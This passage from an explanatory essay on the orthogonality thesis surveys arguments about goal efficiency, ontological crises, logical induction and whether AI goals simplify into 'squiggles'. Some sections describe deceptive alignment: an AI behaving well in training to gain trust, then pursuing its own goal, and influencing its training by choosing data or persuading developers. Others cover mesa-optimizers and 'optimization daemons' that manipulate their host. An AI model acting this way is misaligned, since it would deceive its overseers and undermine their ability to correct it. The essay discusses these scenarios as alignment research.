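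A general model can even be worse than a specialised one of the same size. Grimm and colleagues prove that when an agent cannot represent the whole world accurately, the model that best fits its observations may be wrong for its task, even when another model it could represent would be exactly right for that task.

This explains why a robot that collects only red boxes can have a simpler world model than one that must handle any task. It does not show that a paperclip maximiser could need much less knowledge than an agent with human values. Making as many paperclips as possible involves mining, chemistry, trade and predicting what people will do, all of which involve different planning problems. An ambitious agent may need so many value functions that almost all of its world model must be accurate.

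### Building in a goal and swapping one

Millidge says his argument concerns orthogonality at run time, which means that people can switch a working agent from one goal to another. Orthogonality at design time means only that people could build an agent for any given goal, though different goals could require quite different designs.

A commenter on *orthogonality is expensive* replies that the orthogonality thesis makes only a design-time claim, that for any goal, some possible AI would pursue it. The commenter adds that even if a simple industrial control system is harmless when combined with an intelligent, friendly AI, an intelligent control system built another way could still be dangerous.

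This reply is correct. A robot that has learned to collect red boxes and another that has learned to collect blue ones can be equally fast and have programs of the same length, although neither could do the other's job. Neither needs extra time or code for flexibility it does not use. The strong form of the orthogonality thesis requires that agents with different goals can be equally efficient in this way, not that anyone can exchange their goals once they are working.

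Millidge's point still weakens one argument for the strong form. The textbook agent and AIXI treat the goal as a separate part that can be swapped for any other. If the best practical agents save computation by not keeping the goal separate, we can infer little from these designs about how efficient agents with different goals would compare. Millidge's point also casts doubt on the idea that a paperclip maximiser and an equally capable agent with human-like values would share nearly all their strategy machinery. Their machinery might be equally complex but contain different shortcuts.

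However, every highly capable agent needs considerable run-time flexibility for its instrumental goals. A paperclip maximiser may spend one year studying metallurgy and the next negotiating for land, and it must apply its knowledge to problems its designers never considered. The person in Yudkowsky's payment argument has this ability too, since people can start making paperclips once someone offers enough money. Much of the efficiency loss that Millidge describes may therefore come from general competence, which these agents need whatever their terminal goals.

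### How large the cost could be

Theorists have measured one part of the run-time cost by asking how much an agent must explore before it can pursue a goal that it learns only afterwards. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, consider an agent that explores an unknown world without seeing any rewards. Someone then gives it a reward function, and it must find a nearly optimal policy without exploring further. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of practice runs it needs is

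- |S|²|A|H³/ε² if the reward function could be anything;
- |S||A|H³/ε² if it comes from a limited set that the agent knew about in advance, provided ε is small enough.

Here |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, H the number of steps in each run, and ε the permitted shortfall from the best possible policy. The smaller figure is also what an agent needs for a single known reward function. So preparing for a limited range of goals takes about as many practice runs as preparing for one, but preparing for every possible goal takes |S| times as many, or a million times as many in a world with a million states. Ridel and Cohen prove that no algorithm can do substantially better when the reward function could be anything.

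The penalty grows without limit as the world gets larger, but the calculation assumes that what the agent learns about one state reveals nothing about any other. Real environments have more structure. Iron, for example, behaves much the same in every mine. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) studies worlds in which the effects of actions depend linearly on a set of known features, and finds that the penalty disappears there. The penalty for preparing for any goal therefore depends heavily on how regular the world is.

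Experiments with simulated robots have found that separation moderately reduces performance. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, trained agents on records of movement that contained no rewards, then gave them tasks to perform without further learning or planning. With good training data, the best method reached 85% of the performance of agents trained with the reward for each task. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the figure for this work at about 80% of the performance of leading methods that had finished training on the task.

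Some of that gap comes from how the agent interprets its new goal. It receives a few example states with their rewards and summarises them as a short list of numbers, which controls its policy. The usual method chooses the numbers that minimise the average error across all states. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that this can misjudge the states with the highest rewards, which matter most, and proposes a method that aims to find a better policy. The shortfall of 15% or 20% was therefore measured for particular methods on small tasks, and better methods may reduce it.

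All of these figures concern run-time separation, so none of them measures the gap between two agents designed for different goals. There are only arguments about that gap, and they disagree about which goals would suffer. Christiano worries more about human values than about paperclips, whereas *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that a paperclip maximiser would incur a "compute penalty", because it would have to keep translating between fundamental physics and the everyday idea of a piece of bent wire. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would not need this translation and might win a close competition. The post gives no estimate of the penalty. It may be small, since both agents would need everyday concepts to deal with factories and people, and the paperclip maximiser would have to maintain only one more concept.

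### What would refute the strong form

Yudkowsky accepts that some goals might take more resources to pursue. Avoiding sentient computations, for example, might take an extra 5%. Arbital's answer is that an agent with this goal would simply use the extra resources. It would gain nothing by building more efficient assistants that kept resources for themselves. This shows that the agent could still be competent, but not that it would be as efficient as an agent with a less demanding goal.

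Whether the extra 5% counts against the strong form depends on which agents are compared. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky compared a paperclip maximiser with any other agent that had the same resources, so all overhead counts. But the main Arbital entry compares an agent that wants something for its own sake with one that pursues the same thing for pay. The paid agent would also have to check for sentient computations, so that overhead would be part of the task and would not count. Most of the overhead in Christiano's argument about communication would not count either, because a paid agent would need to send the same details of a complicated goal to its parts.

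The argument about internal competition is a greater threat to the strong form. Imagine that every large agent with an external goal had to use a fifth of its resources to keep its parts loyal, while an agent that valued only its own expansion did not. The loss would come from having an external goal rather than from the difficulty of making paperclips. Yudkowsky has said that special difficulty in continuing to pursue a goal would contradict the thesis, and a 20% loss would also fail his 95% standard.

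A fair test would have to use the best available design for each goal, since a poor design could make any goal look inefficient to pursue. It would also have to compare agents of increasing size. If the efficiency gap shrank towards zero, the strong form would hold even by Christiano's standard. If the gap levelled off at a few per cent, the strong form would hold only by Yudkowsky's. If the gap kept growing, the strong form would fail by both.

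## The case that goals and understanding are bound together

In the efficiency argument, an agent is strategy machinery plus a goal, and the question is what resources are needed to combine them. Jessica Taylor, who reads the strong form of the thesis as a sum of two code lengths, doubts that real agents divide this way. She thinks an agent's goals depend partly on how it understands the world, so better understanding tends to change them.

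Taylor calls this view the Obliqueness Thesis. She rejects both strong orthogonality and the Diagonality Thesis, the view that all goals converge as intelligence increases. She thinks agents' goals change as they become more intelligent, but agents that started with different goals can still end up with different ones. She pictures the relationship between intelligence and goals as an angle. At 90 degrees, intelligence would have no effect on goals, and at 0 degrees it would determine them completely. Her rough guess is 3 degrees, while a commenter on her post guessed 60. Taylor says it is unclear what question she is answering, so neither figure means much yet.

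### Limited agents and ideal ones

In one argument, Taylor points out that no agent can be ideally rational in a complex environment, because working out the expected utility of every policy takes too much computation. Real agents take shortcuts, which leave inconsistencies in their beliefs and preferences. More intelligent agents tend to remove these inconsistencies, partly because others can exploit them, for example by charging an agent with circular preferences for one swap after another. The preferences of intelligent agents therefore look more like a utility function than those of unintelligent agents. Taylor concludes that intelligence and values are not independent, which she thinks refutes the strong form of the thesis and casts doubt on the weak form.

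The argument links intelligence to how consistent an agent's goals are, but it does little to limit what those goals can be. Wanting as many paperclips as possible is consistent, and so is wanting as many staples as possible. Yudkowsky had already accepted that the orthogonality thesis might not cover circular preferences.

The argument matters more for an agent that starts out inconsistent. Suppose it prefers red boxes to blue, blue to green, and green to red. It can break the circle by reversing any one of these preferences, and each choice puts a different colour at the top. The original preferences don't determine which one to reverse, so the agent's eventual goal depends on how it makes them consistent. People are probably more like this agent than like a paperclip maximiser.

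The commenter who guessed 60 degrees replied that at least the weak form holds. In the commenter's view, an arbitrarily intelligent agent should be able to have any coherent utility function, provided its concepts closely match reality, and some path of learning should lead to such an agent. Taylor also says that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible, and uses this to argue against the Diagonality Thesis. Her disagreement is with the strong form.

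### Logical induction

Taylor's second argument uses a theory of how a limited reasoner should handle mathematics. Someone can be unsure what a computer will print because they do not know its input, or because they have not worked out what the program does with it. Ordinary probability theory deals only with the first kind of uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which Taylor co-wrote, describes an algorithm for the second kind.

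The algorithm works like a stock market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the probability the algorithm assigns to the sentence. A theorem prover slowly publishes the sentences it has proved. The algorithm has to set prices so that no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

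Suppose the algorithm kept charging 30 cents for shares in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7", for larger and larger *n*. About one share in ten would pay out, so a program that sold them would make an average of 20 cents per share. To prevent this, the algorithm has to lower the price to about 10 cents, which it learns to do long before the theorem prover reaches those digits.

The price of each sentence eventually settles, because otherwise a program could make money from the endless swings by buying low and selling high. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) also state in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that if the axioms can neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price settles strictly between $0 and $1. Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent set of axioms of the usual kind leaves some sentences about arithmetic undecidable in this sense. Two logical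 inductors could settle on 30 cents and 70 cents for the same undecidable sentence, and no proof would show that either was wrong.

These prices resemble goals, since reasoning does not force every agent to agree on them. But they change as the algorithm runs, because it keeps making them more consistent with its other prices. It is also hard to tell in advance which sentences are undecidable. Taylor imagines adding a symbol for utility to the market's language. The algorithm would then revise its estimates of how good outcomes are, just as it revises its other estimates. She concludes that a logical inductor has no separate part that holds freely chosen values and stays fixed under reflection.

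Whether this would happen to a paperclip maximiser depends on how fully its designers define the utility symbol. If the axioms equate utility with the number of paperclips and define a paperclip precisely, further thought can change only the agent's estimates of how many paperclips there will be. Some of these estimates might depend on undecidable sentences, but as another commenter pointed out, that difficulty would come from the goal itself, and the strong form already allows for it.

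Suppose instead that the axioms assign a utility of 1 to a finished paperclip and 0 to a straight wire, but do not cover half-bent wire. The market will still set a price for "half-bent wire counts", and that price will depend on the trading programs and the patterns they find. Part of the goal then comes from the reasoning machinery. Human values leave many more cases open, so Taylor's argument applies to them more than to paperclips.

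The argument also relies on treating beliefs and values alike. Taylor supports this by showing that a change in one can sometimes cancel out a change in the other. A logical inductor, however, has no goals, and Garrabrant and colleagues say it is not a decision-making algorithm, uses its resources inefficiently and is "ultimately impractical". Its lack of a fixed part is therefore weak evidence that no efficient agent could have one.

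### Parts with aims of their own

Taylor's third argument concerns a natural way to design an agent, with one part that learns about the world and another that specifies the goal. To learn well, the first part might search a huge number of programs for the ones that predict best, and some of those programs could themselves be agents.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser tests millions of programs for forecasting the price of wire, and the best one is a planner whose goal is to make staples. The planner forecasts accurately for a year so that the maximiser comes to rely on it, then predicts disaster for every paperclip factory and success for every staple factory. The maximiser ends up building staple factories, even though its stated goal is still paperclips.

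Taylor calls programs like this "optimization daemons". In one of her examples, a trader inside a logical inductor manipulates the prices to get itself built in the real world. She argues that simple ways of dividing an agent into beliefs and values tend to break down like this when the agent has enough computing power. A working division would probably look very different, and might not separate beliefs from values at all.

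A similar problem could arise in machine learning. Training is a search for a network that scores well on an objective chosen by developers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) explains that the resulting network, an image classifier for example, usually does not search for anything itself. However, a network could learn to search through possible plans and rank them by an objective of its own, which might differ from the developers'. The paper's term for such a network is a "mesa-optimizer".

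The commenter who defended the weak form was confident that designers could build an "immune system" against daemons. An agent that designed itself would then knowingly accept only risks that left its values more or less intact. The commenter did not describe such a defence, so this is more a hope than a solution. But as with the competing processes that worried Christiano, even a defence that needed a lot of resources would count against the strong form only if the amount depended on the agent's goal.

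### When a goal's concepts become obsolete

Taylor's fourth argument is the hardest to answer. It concerns an agent's ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. The most natural way to state a goal is in terms of some ontology. As agents become more intelligent, they replace their ontologies with more accurate ones, and an old goal may have no clear meaning in the new terms, so the agent has to reinterpret it. Taylor concludes that intelligence affects goals by changing the concepts used to state them. She suggests that paperclips make most sense as a goal at around human-level intelligence, and become less natural for an agent that thinks in terms of more fundamental physics.

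*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them at all. AIXI avoids this problem only because its goal concerns nothing beyond its own inputs.

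De Blanc's solution translates each state in the new ontology into states in the old one, then scores it with the old utility function. If φ is the translation, the utility of a new state *s* is *U*(φ(*s*)). A computer searches for φ and a second translation in the opposite direction that together let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the translation matched each end of the new corridor, and the cell next to it, with its counterpart in the old one. It treated the new middle cell as about half of each of the two old middle cells. Only the right-hand end gets a utility of 1, so the agent goes there, as most people would expect.

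Other goals would not translate so neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand one step from the right-hand end, the same translation would give that cell a utility of 1 and the new middle cell about 0.5. The old goal gave no cell an intermediate utility, so the 0.5 comes entirely from the translation.

This method adds little to an agent's description length if the agent keeps its old ontology, because one short procedure can translate any goal. But it could add a lot of computation. De Blanc says the method is ad hoc, works only for certain kinds of models and is intractable for large ones.

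Taylor finds it unsatisfying for another reason. Translation is easy if the new ontology only adds detail to the old one, but discoveries often change the structure as well. Someone who thinks a house has five rooms, and then learns that it has eight with different connections between them, cannot match the two floor plans without distorting one of them. An agent could look for the translation with the least distortion, but there are many ways to measure distortion. Taylor thinks choosing between them is more a matter of preference than rationality, so the agent would need a further preference that its original goal did not supply. A commenter replied that the failure of existing solutions is very weak evidence that no solution exists.

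Defenders of orthogonality expect an agent's goals to carry over when its understanding of the world improves. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* compares this to the rule in science that new theories must still account for familiar observations. Astronomers who put the sun at the centre of the solar system still had to explain why it appears to rise every morning. Similarly, learning better physics should not normally make an agent's values meaningless. The comparison describes what a good translation of those values into the new physics would achieve, but not how to find one.

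Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that a translation must exist for some concepts. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about certain observations but explain them with different underlying concepts. Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which has two useful properties:

- Redundancy: any one of several large, well-separated chunks of the gas is enough to determine the temperature.
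- Mediation: once an agent knows the temperature, the details of one chunk reveal nothing more about the details of another.

Suppose the second agent never uses the word "temperature", but its own concepts fully explain how the chunks are related. Those concepts must contain everything the chunks share, or they would leave some of the relationship unexplained. Each chunk determines the temperature, so the chunks share that information, and the temperature must be a function of the second agent's concepts, whatever they are. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions, only concepts with both properties are guaranteed to translate this way. Concepts that nearly have both properties can be translated approximately.

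The agent that wanted to control the temperature could therefore keep its goal after adopting quantum physics, as long as the new theory made the same predictions about the gas. But Wentworth and Lorell note that concepts with these properties do not always exist. It is not clear whether "paperclip" comes close enough to having them, let alone "a good life". So Taylor may be right that some goals are easier than others to keep as an agent's understanding improves.

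This does not necessarily make the strong form false. A person paid by aliens to make paperclips would also have to decide what counts as a paperclip after a revolution in physics, and to guess what the aliens would accept. If the paid agent is the standard of comparison, its task already includes translating the goal.

*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, an essay on the blog Human Iterations, goes further, arguing that agents with rigid goals would be bad at science. People usually cope with great changes in their view of the world, which the essay attributes to human minds holding and merging many overlapping perspectives. If this is the only way to cope, any AI capable of radical discoveries must be open to changes in its values, and a rigid paperclip maximiser would be too limited to take over the world. But the evidence for that premise comes only from humans. De Blanc's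 agent in the corridor is a small counterexample, because it replaced its entire model of the world and kept its goal.

### Goals that reuse the world model

Taylor also points out that an agent's description can be shorter than the combined descriptions of its parts, because a goal can refer to a concept that the world model already contains.

Suppose an agent's planner and world model together take 10,000 bits. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible takes 600 bits to state from scratch, 500 to describe a paperclip and 100 for the rest. If the world model already describes paperclips as one of 1,024 concepts, 10 bits are enough to refer to that concept, so the goal adds only 110 bits. The goal of collecting pebbles with one particular irregular outline also takes 600 bits to state from scratch, but it adds all 600, because nothing else in the world depends on that outline and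 the world model therefore does not include it.

| | Paperclips | Irregular pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and world model | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Goal stated from scratch | 600 | 600 |
| Goal given the world model | 110 | 600 |
| Whole agent | 10,110 | 10,600 |

In general, leaving out small terms,

K(machinery and goal) ≈ K(machinery) + K(goal) − shared information

The shared information is 490 bits for paperclips and zero for pebbles.

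Taylor takes this to contradict the strong form, and it does contradict her reading of that form, in which an agent's complexity is the sum of the complexities of its parts. But Yudkowsky's claim is that an unusual goal brings no *extra* complication. The pebble collector is exactly as complex as its parts combined, and the paperclip maximiser is less complex than that sum. Neither needs anything beyond its machinery and a statement of its goal. The reduction also cannot be much larger than the complexity of the goal itself, so for a short goal it is small compared with the complexity of a competent agent's machinery.

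The example works better as an objection to the claim that all goals of the same length are equally likely. AIXI gives each program a weight that halves with each extra bit. If agents arose at random with these weights, the paperclip maximiser would be 2⁴⁹⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷, times as likely as the pebble collector. Developers do not pick programs this way, but a training process that favours simple solutions might also favour goals that reuse what a system has already learned.

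Intelligence also affects which goals take few extra bits to specify. A paperclip goal takes the full 600 bits for an agent that knows nothing about offices, but only 110 once the agent has learned what paperclips are. This fits Taylor's idea that goals and understanding are related, but it does not favour paperclips in particular. An agent that deals with people has to model what they want, so a goal of giving them what they want could also reuse a large part of its world model.

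### Whether evolved intelligence is a special case

Taylor observes that the human brain does not seem to have separate components for beliefs and values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) offers an explanation. Natural selection has given organisms what Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology, called "vicarious selectors", which are mechanisms that reject a bad option before it can kill the organism. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. The unpleasant taste also serves as a prediction that eating the berry would make the animal ill. Vision likewise concentrates on dangers and opportunities and ignores most of the background. Since organisms learn what matters to their survival, Heylighen concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

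He also argues that any intelligence in the real world needs values to judge what is relevant. A game of chess with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns could go in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could examine all of these, so an agent has to pick out the few that deserve attention. Heylighen thinks an agent with a single utility function and no other values could not solve this problem, which is known as the frame problem.

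Chess programs suggest that this goes too far. They face the same explosion of possibilities with only the goal of winning, and some play above grandmaster level with 4,096 bytes of code. They use rules of thumb to decide which moves to examine and which positions are promising. These rules do the filtering that Heylighen describes, but they are only means to winning. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn to pay attention to ore and ignore birdsong. The real world is much less predictable than chess, so the maximiser would need far more of these filters. Many of them might be useless for another goal, but they would not have to be terminal values.

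The biological argument does not carry over directly to designed systems, because their developers decide what they learn from, and that need not involve survival. Heylighen agrees that AI systems do not have to maintain themselves as organisms do, and says they have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values. He still denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models, because they learn from human writing, which mixes knowledge with values. He thinks a very intelligent language model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would never propose human bodies as a raw material, because its training makes that continuation far too implausible.

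Even if Heylighen is right about this example, it shows only what training on human writing tends to produce. Different data or rewards could combine the same knowledge with other values. Some of his own points suggest that a system can have the knowledge without the values. He says language models get their goals from users' prompts, so a single network can serve many different goals. He also says developers have to train models to refuse requests for help with bombs or blackmail, which would be unnecessary if knowledge of explosives always came with the right values. Finally, he dismisses the fear that AI will try to dominate people by arguing that a system can reason like a human without a human desire for power.

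## The case that goals become simpler as intelligence grows

Jessica Taylor expects an agent's goals to change as its understanding improves, but she does not predict the direction. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has set out an argument that the goals would become simpler. He pieced it together from Yudkowsky's ideas and does not claim that he or Yudkowsky endorses it. If it is right, the most intelligent agents would have extremely complex strategy machinery and very simple goals, rather than machinery and goals of equal complexity.

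The argument concerns "squiggle maximisers", AIs that want to fill the universe with copies of some small pattern that means nothing to people. Yudkowsky now prefers this name to "paperclip maximiser". He says his original version of the example was about an AI that came to want tiny paperclip-shaped molecules by accident, not one told to make paperclips.

### From compression to squiggles

Ngo treats intelligence as the ability to find and use patterns. Someone who recognises a cat in a photograph can remember "a cat" and a few unusual details instead of the colour of every dot. This is a form of compression, so more intelligent agents should have more compressed representations of the world. An agent also has to represent its goals, and Ngo assumes that these would become more compressed too.

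Ngo then considers which goals would be shortest. A goal is simpler if an agent can score each small region of space separately and add up the results, because it can ignore how the regions affect one another. An agent could count squiggles this way, but nobody could measure the freedom or justice in a speck of matter. A goal is also simpler if its limits are easy to define. Making as many squiggles as possible in the region of the universe that light from here could reach is a simpler goal than making as many as possible in one room, because physics alone defines that region, while the definition of a room has many borderline cases. Ngo calls this part of the argument vague and speculative.

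Developers presumably wouldn't reward an AI for making squiggles. But an AI that knows it is in training might behave well to gain people's trust, then pursue its own goal later. Its behaviour during training would then be much the same whatever it wanted. Many training methods favour simpler networks, and nothing would stop them from simplifying the goal. The AI could end up wanting squiggles without any visible change in its behaviour.

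A mind might also simplify its goals by thinking about them. Ngo's earlier essay *Value systematization* describes how an agent can start treating its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists now treat Newton's laws as a special case of relativity. Utilitarians do this when they decide that honesty and kindness matter only because they increase welfare. Some then define welfare as pleasure alone, and the most extreme would fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Ngo thinks an AI could arrive at squiggles in a similar way.

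Intelligent people can simplify their values to the point of wanting hedonium, but few do. A commenter pointed out that pure hedonistic utilitarianism is a minority view among philosophers. *Value systematization* also notes that people rarely feel any urge to systematise their taste in food.

### What "simple" is measured against

Another commenter imagines an AI that has to choose a number from 1 to 10, and whose goal is to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. If its only concepts are the ten numbers, it needs ten bits to record which ones are acceptable. If it then learns some arithmetic and has 16 concepts for sets of numbers, including "even", it can record the goal in four bits. If it later switched to concepts that did not include "even", recording the goal would take more bits again, although the AI would have accepted the same numbers throughout.

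To tell whether a goal has become simpler, one therefore has to describe it before and after in the same language, such as an ordinary programming language with no built-in knowledge of the world. In the notation used earlier, better concepts reduce K(goal | world model), but K(goal) can stay the same. An agent that cared about music and friendship could come to want squiggles only if its goal changed, and it would then make different choices.

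Squiggles might not be the simplest goal, even by the agent's own measure of simplicity. *Value systematization* points out that a superintelligence would have concepts at many scales, as people do. It could refer briefly to any concept it already had, whether a molecule or a civilisation. Maximising power or intelligence might therefore be a fairly simple goal for it, and maximising human flourishing might be only slightly more complex.

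In a later comment, Ngo argued that the representation of a dog should include more than a reference to the concept. It should also include whatever the mind needs to use the concept, such as its representations of fur and noses. Otherwise, every concept with its own neuron would be equally simple. By this measure, human flourishing is complicated again. But an agent that deals with people needs most of the knowledge involved in representing flourishing anyway, so dropping flourishing from its goals would make the agent only slightly simpler.

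*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) notes that people who discuss training's preference for simplicity usually mean the simplicity of the goal alone, not of all the weights that produce the behaviour. Training adjusts the whole network, so the simplicity of the whole network seems more relevant, and by that measure squiggles have a much smaller advantage.

### Whether compressing concepts compresses goals

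Some commenters objected that the reason for simplifying a world model doesn't apply to goals. A world model has to fit the evidence, and a shorter one often predicts better, but no evidence makes a shorter goal more correct. When an agent's understanding of physics improves, it should restate its goal in the new terms as faithfully as it can, and the result need not be any simpler.

Another objection is that compression does not particularly favour small things. An image-recognition network compresses thousands of pixels into a few features, but its later layers respond to whole dogs rather than tiny patches. A mind that cared about highly compressed features might care about structures as large as these.

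Ngo replies that there is no sharp distinction between goals and beliefs. In people, wanting something is often much like believing that it would be good, and he finds that his own mind tries to simplify his moral goals roughly as it simplifies his beliefs. He also argues that simpler goals are more practical, because an agent with many conflicting goals will struggle to act consistently. If it pursues those goals hard, it will keep running into borderline cases. Deciding each case arbitrarily would make its goals more and more complex, whereas a few general principles could settle them all.

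This is a good reason for an agent to organise its goals, but not to reduce them to one. An agent that values both paperclips and staples can settle every conflict between them by deciding that a staple is worth two paperclips, which makes its goal slightly longer to describe.

In a follow-up post, Ngo weakens the claim about compression. In principle, all of chemistry follows from the basic laws of particle physics, but deriving it takes far too long, so an intelligent mind stores the chemistry as well. He gives the example of a park ranger who knows many facts about animals and then learns about evolution. The ranger could now forget some of the facts and work them out again when necessary, but remembering them is quicker, so the theory organises the ranger's knowledge without reducing it. Ngo therefore replaces compression with "systematicity", the extent to which a mind arranges its representations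 in a hierarchy, with simple ones at the top from which it could derive the rest.

An agent organised like this could have a short terminal goal and still become more complex overall. A utilitarian who stops valuing honesty for its own sake still has to know when honesty increases welfare, so the information about honesty moves from the goal to the strategy machinery. *Value systematization* acknowledges that simpler values may need more complex strategies, which casts doubt on how much simpler the whole AI would be.

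### The paramecium, the dog and the human

One commenter argued that goals seem to become more complicated as intelligence increases from a paramecium to a dog to a human. A more intelligent mind may represent any given thing more compactly, but it also represents more things. People, for example, have an idea of calculus, which mice lack. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that the commenter could not understand.

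Suppose one mind has 100 concepts that take 50 bits each, and a more intelligent mind has 10,000 that take 10 bits each. The more intelligent mind's concepts take 100,000 bits in total, while the other's take only 5,000. Similarly, each goal could become simpler as intelligence grows while the goals as a whole become more complex.

The comparison between species is only suggestive, since these organisms evolved different bodies and ways of life as well as different levels of intelligence. Some of the extra human goals may also be instrumental or instances of a simpler goal. For example, Tao might want to prove a particular theorem because he enjoys mathematics.

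Following a single mind as it develops would be more informative. Another commenter reported that their moral goals had grown more complicated as they gained wisdom since childhood, because each major change of belief made them appreciate more deeply the details of what they cared about. This report and Ngo's sense that his mind tries to simplify its morals are each one person's impression.

### Simplifying a goal or losing it

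Several commenters pointed out that good compression preserves whatever is important. An agent that simplifies its goal by dropping something it cared about has done badly by its own standards. This is also why Gandhi, in a thought experiment, refuses a pill that would make him want to murder people.

Ngo answers that keeping a goal unchanged can take a great deal of work. *Coalitional agency*, his third post on the subject, describes a medieval believer who wants above all to get their soul into heaven, then realises that neither souls nor heaven exist. To keep the old goal, the believer would have to preserve much of their old picture of the world and act on convoluted hypotheticals about it. They would do better to drop the goal or replace it with a related one, such as avoiding torture while alive.

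Less drastic discoveries can cause similar trouble. Someone might have a goal about air and then learn that air is mostly nitrogen and oxygen. They would have to decide whether a slightly different mixture, or the same mixture at a very different pressure, still counts as air. Ngo suggests they might end up with a goal about gases in general, because that is easier to define.

These examples show that new knowledge can make an old goal longer and give an agent some reason to simplify it, but not that the agent would keep simplifying until it wanted only squiggles. A superintelligence would have plenty of room for a long goal, so it would save little by giving up most of what it wanted.

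Ngo finds this objection compelling. He expects AIs to protect their goals however intelligent they become, even if that makes them somewhat less intelligent. *Value systematization* calls this tendency "conservatism". It suggests that early human-level AIs may be more conservative than people, because human brains have tighter limits on size and data and so need to simplify more. Ngo notes that conservatism is mainly a reason to doubt that AIs will value squiggles, not that they will have other harmful goals.

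*Coalitional agency* tries to combine the two tendencies. It treats an agent's goals as parties that bargain with each other and with a further goal of making the whole set more systematic. Squiggle maximisers appear only if this further goal has unlimited bargaining power. Otherwise, goals that gained influence early can keep some of it, so agents with different histories end up with different goals.

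Ngo calls this picture "speculative and vague". It also requires an AI to have some control over how it changes. A neural network cannot simply refuse an update to its weights the way Gandhi can refuse a pill, so it would have to influence its training indirectly, perhaps by choosing the data or persuading its developers.

Even a strong tendency towards simple goals would not refute the orthogonality thesis, which Ngo says was always about which agents are possible, not which are likely. He thinks it would be extreme to claim that goals and beliefs are uncorrelated, since superintelligences would then be just as likely as humans to have goals about souls or phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. The tendency would threaten the strong form of the thesis only if an agent needed extra machinery to stop a complicated goal from becoming simpler.

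### Yudkowsky's estimate

Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that his own argument does not depend on squiggles being small or simple, and that they could be giant mechanical clocks. His argument depends on their being worthless even from a very broad-minded view of what has value.

He still considers small squiggles an obvious guess, because many utility functions give one point for each object of a certain kind, and an agent gets the most points by making each object as small as possible while ensuring it still counts. This reasoning doesn't depend on compression, so it would work just as well if the object took a million bits to describe.

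When asked for rough odds, Yudkowsky put the chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles at about one in four. He had never considered the question before, and thought his estimate could be off by a factor of ten or even a hundred in either direction. If the factor of a hundred applies to the odds, the probability could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 97%.

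He also said it would not shock him if AIs ended up with goals far more complicated than human ones. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, might create preferences much faster than evolution and human learning do. Many of these preferences might then survive the AI's reflection on them, though he thinks this is much less likely than their being created. Alternatively, random details in the AI's first way of reflecting on its goals might become permanent.

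*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, illustrates how such preferences could arise. Squirrels hoard nuts by instinct because their ancestors had to survive winter before they could understand it. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs probably go through a similar stage, and that a superintelligence could inherit "a variety of messy and mistargeted goals" from it. An AI's goals and strategy machinery might then grow more complex together for a while, but only because the same training produced both.

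### What would show which way goals change

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats simplicity as one influence among several. Training strengthens whatever motivations lead to rewarded behaviour, and very different motivations can do this equally well. A preference for simplicity might favour one general goal, while a preference for speed might favour a collection of narrow habits, since an AI can act on a habit without working out how it serves a distant aim. Habits are more likely to be enough if the training tasks are all alike. A general goal also helps the AI with tasks for which it has no habit, so more varied training should produce fewer and more general motivations.

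Simplification can also make a goal narrower. *Value systematization* gives the example of an AI that wants resources of any kind and then trains only in settings where money is the sole resource. If money is the simpler concept, the AI may come to want only money.

Researchers could test whether goals become simpler or more complex as intelligence grows by comparing increasingly capable versions of an AI. They could offer each version choices between outcomes that don't affect what it can do later, which would remove most instrumental reasons for preferring one. They would then look for the shortest rule that predicts each version's choices, writing every rule in the same language so that their lengths can be compared.

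- Goals are shrinking if a shorter rule predicts the choices of the more capable versions equally well, because those versions ignore differences that used to matter to them.
- Goals are growing if the more capable versions care about new differences and the rule has to become longer to cover them.
- Goals are unchanged if the choices stay the same, even if the AI represents them more compactly, like the one that learned the concept "even".

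Researchers could show that an AI's goal had become simpler more easily than they could show it had become more complex, because they can rarely rule out a shorter equivalent of a long rule. They would also have to test the AI when it did not suspect a test, because in Ngo's scenario its goal becomes simpler while it keeps behaving as its trainers want.

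## How much machinery competence needs, whatever the goal

A superintelligence that simplified its goal until it wanted only squiggles would still have to find materials, build machines and deal with anyone who objected. Several theorems set a minimum on the machinery needed for tasks like these, mostly for the world model rather than the planner.

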